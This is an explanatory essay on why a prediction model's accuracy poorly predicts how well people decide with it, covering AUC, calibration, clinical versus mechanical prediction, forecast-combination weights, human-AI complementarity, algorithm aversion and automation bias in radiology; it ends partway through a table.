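# Why a model's predictive accuracy is a weak guide to how well people decide with it

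## What predictive validity measures, and what it leaves out

A prediction model is a fixed procedure that takes recorded facts about a case and forecasts something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will default, whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Some models are points tables that fit on a sheet of paper and others are large neural networks. The forecast can be a category, a score or a probability. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use such models, but the final decision is often made by a person, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, who reads the forecast and may disagree with it.

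People usually judge a model by its predictive validity, which is how well its scores match the outcomes it forecasts, measured on recorded cases. High predictive validity is worth having, but it is a property of the model and is easy to mistake for a property of the decisions people make with it.

### Scoring a model on past cases

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess that included an early model for predicting human behaviour. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and number of previous offences, were favourable for each man. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports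 the results at the two ends of the scale. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Predictive validity, in its simplest form, is this relationship between the count and the outcome.

Testers today follow the same plan with more care. They take past cases whose outcomes are on record, run the model on the facts available before the outcome, and compare. Normally they use cases that played no part in building the model, since its builders may have fitted it to accidents in their own data. (Burgess largely escaped this problem, because he fixed the list of factors in advance and gave each the same weight.)

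Suppose a model scores five past parolees. The two who reoffended had scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the three who did not had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest summary of the model's performance is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of reoffending, the model is right about three of the five. If the cut-off is 0.35, it is right about four. The scores are the same in both cases, so accuracy depends partly on where someone sets the cut-off.

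A common measure that avoids this is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, there are six ways to pair a man who reoffended with a man who did not. The reoffender has the higher score in every pair except the one where he has 0.4 and the other man has 0.6, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

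The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every score were divided by ten and an 80% risk became 8%. Anyone who has to act on the stated risk therefore also needs to check the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model assigns a risk of 20% to 200 cases and about 40 of them turn out to have the outcome, it is well calibrated at that level. If 80 do, the true risk is twice the stated one.

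A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If 250 of 1,000 parolees reoffend, a model that gives every parolee a 25% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between them. Burgess's count of favourable factors ranks the men well, but a count of 16 can't be read as a probability until someone looks up how often men with that count reoffended in the past.

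All of these measures use only scores and outcomes. They don't record what people think when they read a score, because nobody reads the scores during the test. The recorded cases may also differ from those in which people will use the model. Burgess's 3,000 men had all received parole, but a parole board that adopted his count would apply it to every applicant, including the kinds of men earlier boards had kept in prison. The AUC also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however serious the mistake would be in practice, though other measures weight errors by how serious they are.

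### From a score to an outcome

A parole board member who reads that a prisoner has a 25% risk of reoffending must first interpret the number. It may seem low to her, since three in four prisoners with that risk do not reoffend, or high, if most of the prisoners she sees have a risk closer to 15%.

She then weighs the score against the file, the hearing, and anything else she has, such as a letter from an employer who is holding a job open. Some of this information will be new, and some will already have gone into the score. If she counts the man's long record against him when the score already reflects it, she counts it twice. She then reaches her own judgment, which may match the model's, move partway towards it, or ignore it.

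After that the board acts, and its options rarely correspond to the scale of the score. It can grant parole, refuse it, or attach conditions, and the best condition for this man may be a treatment programme that is full. The board's action then affects his risk. Close supervision might reduce it from 25% to 10%, and the forecast would then look too high, partly because someone acted on it.

Accuracy and the value of the result can rise or fall at each of these steps, but a validation study covers only what happens before the first one. This is why people can make mediocre decisions using a model with excellent validation results, and why a fairly crude model can help a good deal if its user knows when to rely on it.

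### Three performances to compare

To compare how well a person and a model do together with how well each does alone, a researcher needs three measurements on the same kind of case. "Human alone" is how accurately people judge without seeing the model's output. "Model alone" is how accurate the model's output is when taken as the final answer. "Joint accuracy" is the accuracy of the "team", meaning a person who sees the model's output and then makes the final judgment.

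There are two quite different ways for a team to count as an improvement. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the model. Complementarity is more demanding, since the team must do better than both the human alone and the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it in terms of error. Write L for the average error on a set of cases with known outcomes. A team achieves complementarity on those cases when

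L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) },

that is, when its error is below the smaller of the other two. Some researchers call the same thing synergy.

Whether pairing doctors with a model appears to improve accuracy depends on the baseline. Suppose doctors working alone reach the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, the model alone in 80%, and doctors who see the model's answer in 77%. A hospital could correctly report that the model raised its doctors' accuracy by seven percentage points and cut their errors from 30 in every 100 cases to 23, a reduction of almost a quarter. A critic could correctly report that putting a doctor between the model and the patient lowered accuracy by three points and raised errors from 20 to 23, an increase of 15%. The team achieved augmentation, because it was more accurate than doctors alone, but not complementarity, which would also require it to be more accurate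 than the model alone.

Which report matters depends on what the hospital would do without the team. If the law or the hospital's own rules require a doctor to make the diagnosis, the realistic alternative is the doctor alone, and 77% is a clear gain. If the hospital could let the model's answer stand, it is paying for a doctor's time and getting a slightly less accurate result. If a study leaves out the model-alone figure, readers cannot tell these situations apart and should be wary of any general claim that people and AI "work better together".

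Complementarity also has limits as a standard, several of which Ferrario and colleagues describe. It is relative, so a team that is right 48% of the time meets it if the human alone is right 40% of the time and the model alone 45%, even though the team is wrong more often than right. In its basic form it is also a yes-or-no property, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a gain of ten points, and the extra time or training required for either isn't counted. Researchers can establish it only once they know the true outcomes, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the model for a current patient.

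### The formula against the expert

The systematic comparison of people with formulas developed largely in psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgment or a fixed arithmetic rule predicts better from the same facts about a person. As Recht explains, the question covers only problems with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a patient will respond to a treatment, and data in a form that a machine can process. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

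According to Grove and Meehl, about 20 such comparisons existed by then, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. (Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but a later look at its statistics showed a tie.) In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students using aptitude scores, school records, interest and personality tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview with each student. The competing equation used only the aptitude score and the school record. It matched the counsellors for female students and beat them for male students.

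In another of these early studies, the arithmetic relied on human judgment. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 85% and the psychiatric staff for about 49%. The items on the scale were largely psychiatric impressions of the sort clinicians form from a patient's history and an examination. Clinicians supplied these impressions but predicted less accurately than the scale when they combined them in their heads.

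In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer made this distinction explicit by separating how data are gathered from how they are combined. A person or a mechanical procedure can do either job. Sawyer also described two ways of using human and mechanical prediction in sequence, which Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*. In "clinical synthesis", which is the team as defined above, the decision-maker sees the formula's prediction along with the other information and then makes the final judgment. In "mechanical synthesis", the person makes a prediction first, and a formula then combines it, at a fixed weight, with the other information. This is an early version of statistical combination, in which a formula merges separately recorded human and model judgments and nobody adjusts the result.

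*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published in full by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, is the best-known comparison of formulas with experts. It is a meta-analysis, or pooled statistical review, of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and success in training. Grove and Meehl had already reported its main count in 1996. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. "Clearly" here means a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

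That count is stronger than it first looks because in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. The clinicians' training and experience also made little or no difference to how they fared against the formula. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they do not point to a field in which unaided experts reliably beat the formula. A later review of 48 predictions, which Recht cites, found much the same pattern. The formula did better in 52% of them, the two were about equal in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

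Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition, because researchers judge predictions by their average success. If 70 of 100 patients who look identical in the data recover, a rule that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician who has only the same data and predicts recovery for 60 and no recovery for 40 will be right 54 times on average, because the data give no basis for choosing which 40. As long as the future resembles the past, a clinician can beat the best rule only with facts from outside the data.

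Meehl knew that such facts exist. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who hears about the leg will rightly drop the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl argued that clinicians who act on such facts should still be judged by their average accuracy, which includes the times they wrongly thought they had found one. The studies support him to the extent that clinicians with extra information seldom predicted better than the models.

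None of this shows how well an expert would decide with the formula's help. In the earlier example, the doctors were right 70% of the time and the model 80%. If each case has only two possible answers, one pattern that fits these figures is that doctor and model agree on 70 cases in every 100 and are both right in 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right in 20 and the doctor in 10. If the doctors now see the model's answers and change their minds only where the two disagree, joint accuracy could fall anywhere between 60% and 90%, depending on which disagreements they concede. The team at 77% got 17 of the 30 right and would have needed at least 21 to beat the model. We can't predict from the two solo scores whether a team will do that.

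Some professionals said that they used both equations and their own judgment and saw no conflict. Grove and Meehl replied that when an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well and the admissions committee expects the opposite, the school still has to admit or refuse, so it must go against one of the predictions. They were right that using both methods doesn't avoid this choice. But their argument doesn't show how often the school goes against the correct prediction when the committee has read the equation's forecast before making up its mind.

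The large reviews are of limited help here because they sort predictions into only two groups, human and mechanical. Neumann and colleagues note that clinical synthesis, in which an expert sees a formula's output and then makes the final prediction, counts as human. Experts who had seen the output would therefore be grouped with experts who had not. Clinical synthesis was fairly common. In a 1987 survey of 163 industrial and organisational psychologists, cited by Neumann and colleagues, 41.8% said they used it when they assessed individuals, 2.5% let a formula combine the information, and the rest relied on judgment alone.

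The limited early evidence on how well experts predict with a formula's help depended on the baseline. Sawyer's review found that clinicians who had the formula's prediction still predicted less well than the formula did. Later experiments that Neumann and colleagues describe found that people who could adjust an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than people who worked without one.

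## When combining two predictions can beat the better one

In statistical combination, a formula merges two recorded predictions. The result can be more accurate than the better of the two, even when the other is clearly worse. Whether it is depends on how much the two predictions err in the same direction on the same cases. This overlap also partly determines how much a person could gain from a model's prediction, regardless of how people think.

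### Averaging two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked out the basic rule in a 1969 paper on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). Granger (2001) recalled that a simple average of two forecasts had been more accurate than either, which raised the question of whether a weighted average would do better still. Most statisticians and businessmen at the time looked for the better forecast and discarded the other. Bates and Granger thought this unwise because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information".

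Suppose a hospital gets two daily forecasts of how many patients will come to its emergency department, one from a model and one from an experienced planner. Both are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero over time. The typical size of the model's error (its standard deviation) is 10 patients, and the planner's is 14. If the model's forecast is 10 too high one day and the planner's is 14 too low, their average is only 2 too low. If both are too high by those amounts, the average is 12 too high, which is worse than the model's forecast alone.

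The error correlation, r, measures which of these situations is more typical. It is 1 if the two errors always rise and fall together, 0 if there is no such tendency, and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions. Write s1 for the error size of the better forecast and s2 for that of the worse one. If the worse forecast gets a weight w and the better one gets 1 − w, the combined error is the same weighted mix of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over many days gives the variance, which is the square of the typical error:

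variance = (1 − w)² s1² + w² s2² + 2w(1 − w) r s1 s2

Now start with the better forecast alone, where w is zero, and give the worse one a very small weight. The terms in w² are then negligible, and the variance is roughly s1² − 2w s1(s1 − r s2). That is an improvement on s1² only if s1 is larger than r s2, or in other words if

r < s1 / s2.

Above this limit, the variance rises from the start and keeps rising, because its graph against w is U-shaped, so larger weights don't help either. The hospital's limit is 10/14, or about 0.71. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, the limit would be 1, and averaging them would help unless their errors were perfectly correlated.

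Below the limit, the weight on the worse forecast that makes the variance as small as possible is

w = (s1² − r s1 s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 r s1 s2).

For the hospital, the formulas give these results. Whatever the true correlation is, the fourth column uses a weight of 0.34, which would be best if the errors were uncorrelated.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the planner | Error with the best weight | Error if the weights ignore the correlation | Error of a plain average |
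|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.17 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the planner's forecast is useful even though its typical error is 40% larger than the model's. A plain average of the two is worse than the model alone when the correlation is 0.8. It stops helping at about 0.37, well below the limit of 0.71, because it gives the planner's forecast more weight than its record justifies.

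The negative weight in the last row means that the hospital should move its forecast away from the planner's. When the errors are this similar, the planner tends to miss in the same direction as the model and by more, so a planner's forecast above the model's suggests that the model's is also too high. The gain is tiny, and *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that in this range the uncertainty of the result depends strongly on the correlation. If the hospital used these weights and the true correlation was 0.6, its typical error would be 10.4, worse than the model's.

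The hospital has to estimate the weights from past errors, and a badly estimated weight can add more error than weighting removes. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the extra variance equals the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight would lose all its advantage over a plain average if the hospital's estimate of it was typically off by about 0.23. This helps explain the puzzle in the title, which is that plain averages often do better than "optimal" ones.

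Ignoring the correlation can also be safer than estimating it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites extensive comparisons from 1974 and 1983 in which weights that left out correlations did better than weights based on estimates of them. With the hospital's figures, ignoring a correlation of 0.3 barely reduces accuracy, but ignoring one of 0.8 makes the combination worse than the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar limit for a person who treats overlapping evidence as if it were independent. If the overlap is too large, the person and model together cannot beat the better of the two, however accurate the model is.

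A worse forecast can improve a better one in practice too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system built on large language models. On one set of questions, the system's error score was 0.126, and the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had an error score of 0.111. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

### Yes-or-no judgments

Unlike numerical errors, two wrong yes-or-no answers can't cancel out. As in the earlier example of doctors who see a model's diagnosis, combining two answers can help only where they disagree, and the combined accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which at least one of them is right.

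This ceiling also depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so the ceiling is 96%. The ceiling falls to about 90% with an error correlation of 0.4, and to about 83% with a correlation of 0.8.

To get near the ceiling, a combination has to pick the right answer when its two members disagree. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that using the members' confidence isn't enough, even if both are well calibrated. They considered every fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities for a case into a yes or a no, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident member. Even to guarantee that it is never less accurate than the *less* accurate member, a rule must always follow the same member, except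 in cases where another member is completely certain.

The proof is a recipe for building cases in which a given rule fails. Applied to averaging, it can produce these 146 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 30% | none |
| 63 | 90% | 100% | all |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | all |
| 7 | 30% | 90% | none |
| 63 | 100% | 90% | all |
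| 3 | 30% | 100% | all |

Both members are calibrated. The doctor gives 90% to 70 patients, of whom 63 have the disease, 30% to ten patients, of whom three have it, and 100% to 66 patients, all of whom have it. The same is true of the model. If a probability above 50% counts as a yes, the doctor and the model are each wrong about ten patients on their own. But each of the 14 healthy patients gets 90% from one member and 30% from the other, so averaging gives them all 60% and is wrong about every one. Following the more confident member leads to the same 14 errors, since 90% is further from 50% than 30% is.

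The rules fail because the doctor's 90% predictions are calibrated across all the patients who receive them, but not necessarily across the few to whom the model gives 30%. Here none of those few has the disease. Anyone with a record of both predictions and the outcomes could see this and adopt the better rule of answering no when one member gives 90% and the other 30%. That rule would be right about all 146 patients. It would fail in a hospital with a different pattern, so it has to come from data on the two members together.

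The exception for certainty allows one safe arrangement, in which one member makes the decisions and the second overrules the first only when its own forecast is exactly 0% or 100%. If every patient with a 100% forecast has the disease, so does every patient in any subgroup of them, whatever the first member predicts. The same isn't true of a 95% forecast, because the rate of disease can be lower in some subgroups. The arrangement suits a second member whose only job is to catch obvious mistakes, but that member must always be right when it is certain.

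The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary rule does worse than both members. It also applies to counts of right and wrong answers, whereas under squared error, as Peng and colleagues note, a plain average of probabilities never does worse than the less accurate member. In the hospital's forecasts, for example, the average at a correlation of 0.8 was less accurate than the model but more accurate than the planner.

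*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes the theorem as applying to rules that use only the members' overall accuracy. The theorem also covers rules that use the probabilities for each case. But Campagner and colleagues are right that a combination can also draw on the circumstances of the case, which the theorem leaves out, and that any gain has to come from one member correcting the other's errors.

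### Learning how the errors overlap

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a formula for combining two predictions, fitted to how both members of a pair did on cases with known answers. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. The set contained 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion, and at least six people judged each version.

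In the statistical model, each member has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. The scores contain noise, which may be correlated between the two members. The researchers used photographs with known categories to estimate how well each member distinguished the categories, how its confidence related to its scores, and how strongly the two members' noise was correlated. They then used the formula to calculate the most probable category for each new photograph from both members' answers and confidence.

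Write dH and dM for how far the correct category stands out from the noise for the human and for the machine. In the researchers' analysis, the accuracy of the pair depends on

D = √[(dH² + dM² − 2r dH dM) / (1 − r²)],

where r is the correlation of the underlying scores, not of the right and wrong answers. This is the hospital's problem in another form, since a strong signal is equivalent to a forecast with a small error. If the machine is the weaker member, D equals dH when r is exactly dM/dH, and at that point the machine adds nothing. Take a question with two possible answers, a human who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 70% of the time. The best combination is right about 84% of the time if r is zero and 81% if it is 0.3. At 0.62 it is no better than the human.

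The estimated correlations were about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. A machine that was less accurate than a person could therefore help that person more than a second person could. Likewise, adding a person to a machine could improve accuracy more than adding a second machine that was more accurate than the person. AlexNet, an older network, was sometimes too inaccurate for this to work.

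Steyvers and colleagues define "complementarity" differently from the earlier definition, as a human-machine pair beating both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This is harder than beating the better single member, because under their formula a pair is at least as accurate as either of its members. They found that the human and the machine had to be fairly similar in accuracy to meet this standard, but a pair can beat its better member across a wider range of differences in accuracy.

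On the experiment's most distorted photographs, combining only the two members' answers gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. When the formula also used both members' confidence and estimates of which categories each tended to confuse, it was right 74.8% of the time.

### A proposed limit that fails its own checks

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* to have found the exact error correlation above which no way of combining two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. They assume a yes-or-no question on which each member's evidence follows a bell curve, with the same spread whichever answer is true. They also assume that confidence rises with the strength of the evidence and that the members don't discuss the case. When the members are equally accurate, the limit is roughly equal to that accuracy, so two who are each right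 80% of the time could gain only if their error correlation was below about 0.8.

The derivation doesn't support this. At 80% accuracy, the paper's formula gives a limit of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. A footnote restricts the formula to members who are barely better than guessing, but the paper then applies the simplified version at 75% and 80%. The paper also states that nearly perfect members need a correlation near zero, but a limit equal to their accuracy would be close to 1. A second formula, for the accuracy of the best possible team, gives 97.7% for two independent members who are each right 80% of the time. The team's answer always comes from one of its members, and both are wrong 4% of the time, so the team can be right at most 96% of the time.

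The claim that gains are impossible above the limit also fails under the paper's own assumptions if the two members' evidence is jointly normal (the usual two-variable form of the bell curve). Adding up the evidence of two equally accurate members then helps at any correlation below 1. In one of the paper's examples, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time, have an error correlation of 0.8, and supposedly can't gain from any such combination. Adding up their evidence would make them right about 75.2% of the time, a gain hardly worth having.

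In an analysis of 4,000 human-machine pairs from the photograph experiment, Guo and colleagues report that pairs with overlap below their limit gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained only 0.3. However, they describe the data as 145 people and 20 machine models, which would make at most 2,900 pairs. Their finding that less overlap goes with larger gains agrees with the earlier work, but the specific limit shouldn't be used to decide whether a team is worth trying.

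### What a model's own accuracy leaves out

A model's best partner may be less accurate than the alternatives. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions typical of checking AI systems, such as whether a statement is true or an AI agent's plan is safe. The human answer was the most common one among three raters. It was right 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than Google's Gemini (63.4%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (65.3%).

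Combining Sonnet with the humans nevertheless had more potential than combining it with Gemini. The error correlation was 0.41 for human-model pairs and 0.60 for the two models, and the ceiling on the test questions was at least 78.1% for a model paired with humans, compared with 74.9% for the two models. In practice, however, the rules the researchers tried for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

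Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, changed the overlap by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 models different instructions while keeping the human forecasts the same. Both the people and the models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and a formula combined their predictions. The human predictions alone, after a best-fit rescaling, had a mean squared error of 0.00524.

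| Instruction to the AI | AI's own error (thousandths) | Error correlation with humans | Combined error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 28.5 | 0.22 | 5.10 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 23.0 | 0.18 | 5.20 |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 18.5 | 0.21 | 5.19 |
| Argue against the usual view | 35.1 | −0.34 | 4.90 |

The least accurate version of the AI produced the best combination, because its errors tended to go in the opposite direction from the human errors. The most accurate version was among the least useful. All the gains are small, and the differences between the first three combinations are too small to mean much. On a second set of questions, about future events, the error correlation was 0.96 and combining the ordinary forecasts gained nothing. That correlation may be unreliable, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51,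 worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

Byun and Wilder's formula is for someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. If they knew, any new information in its predictions would help. Byun and Wilder proved that even without this knowledge, a combination can guarantee an improvement on the human if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires a more accurate AI, a less accurate human, or both.

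A validation study of the model alone would supply only the second column of that table. The error correlation and the possible gain also depend on the other member, so estimating them requires recording both members' predictions separately for the same cases and comparing each set with the outcomes.

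## How people use a model's prediction

A formula combines two predictions at fixed weights, but a person who sees a model's prediction must decide case by case whether to change their own answer. They can go wrong by rejecting the model when it is right (under-reliance) or by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance). How much harm each kind of mistake does depends on how many cases allow it.

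### Four kinds of case

Take again the doctors who are right in 70 of 100 cases and the model that is right in 80, with only the model right in 20 cases and only the doctors in 10. Write *a* for the share of the 20 cases in which they accept the model's correct advice, and *b* for the share of the 10 in which they give up their own correct answer for the model's wrong one. The team then gets this many cases right:

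60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *b*).

If the doctors accept 70% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, they get 60 + 14 + 6 = 80 cases right, the same as the model alone and ten fewer than the maximum.

Suppose a developer then replaces the model with one that is right in 90 cases, and the doctors respond to good and bad advice as before.

| Who would be right alone | Model right in 80 | Model right in 90 |
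|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 65 |
| Only the model | 20 | 25 |
| Only the doctors | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |
| **Team, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4** | **80** | **85.5** |

The model has gained 10 points and the team only 5.5, so the team, which used to match the model, is now less accurate. The doctors are as good as they were, but they now have 25 chances to reject good advice and only five to correct one of the model's mistakes. To match the new model, they would have to accept 88% of its good advice instead of 70%. Even if they never followed bad advice, they would need to accept 80% of the good advice.

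Telling the doctors to trust the model more would help only to a limited extent. If they accept the same share *t* of its advice whether it is right or wrong, the team with the first model gets 70 + 10*t* cases right, which is between the doctors' 70 and the model's 80. To do better than a model that is more accurate than they are, people must accept correct advice at a higher rate than wrong advice. With the first model, the doctors must reject wrong advice in more cases than they reject correct advice, which means 10(1 − *b*) > 20(1 − *a*).

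This calculation assumes that nobody changes an answer the model agrees with. That is reasonable when there are only two possible answers. When there are more, a doctor and a model may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may lead the doctor to look again and find the right one. The calculation also assumes that doctors examine each case as carefully as they would without the model, that all mistakes are equally serious, and that *a* and *b* stay the same when the model changes. But people may trust a better model more, or no longer know where it goes wrong. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* without a record of what the doctors would have answered alone.

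### Losing confidence after seeing errors

People often turn away from a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the ranks, using the same data. Some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

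The model was the better choice in this task, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant.

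Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of results, and for 83% of them the model had been more accurate. Among that 83%, the aversion was still statistically clear in three of the four experiments that tested for it.

In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's results gave it 2.49. Seeing their own errors didn't consistently lower people's confidence in themselves. It is reasonable to trust a model less after learning that it is imperfect, but the decision to use it should depend on how it compares with the alternative. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

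*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This may be compatible with the finding of algorithm aversion, because the control group in the first aversion experiment had more confidence in the model (3.04) than in themselves (2.70). The aversion appeared after people had seen the model's errors.

In the experiments, people chose once, before seeing the cases, whether to rely on themselves or the model. In the calculation, those who relied on themselves set both *a* and *b* to 0, and those who relied on the model set both to 1. Most users of a model have options in between, which can make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

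### Counting the same evidence twice

People who take a model's advice into account can still combine it badly with what they know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

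The researchers judged the accuracy of these answers by how well they agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists in the study. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

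When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The flat average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident that a condition was absent.

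Agarwal and colleagues trace the pattern to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the statistical model that best fits their answers, the AI's evidence has a weight of 0.26 and their own has 0.88, whereas someone correctly combining two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Underweighting alone would lose some of the AI's benefit but do no harm, because radiologists would still adjust their judgments in the right direction, but not far enough.

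Radiologists' more damaging mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 25%. The AI's odds of 1 to 3 are three times the average patient's odds of 1 to 9, so if she treats the prediction as new evidence, she will triple her own even odds and arrive at 75%. If she gives the AI as little weight as radiologists actually did, she will arrive at about 57%. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives about 50% to X-rays like this one, a prediction of 25% should lower her estimate.

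The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if someone treated the AI's evidence as independent. The last column shows how the radiologists' error, which averaged about 0.22, changed when they saw the AI's prediction.

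| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not overstated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, evidence overstated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out.

If radiologists keep making these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more should go to the two together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The averages also hide differences between radiologists. With the AI, 48% did improve, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more correctly gained more from AI. They leave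 open whether their own findings apply to generative AI.

### Following wrong advice

In mammography, which uses X-rays to look for breast cancer, the main worry is automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard reporting scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

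| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
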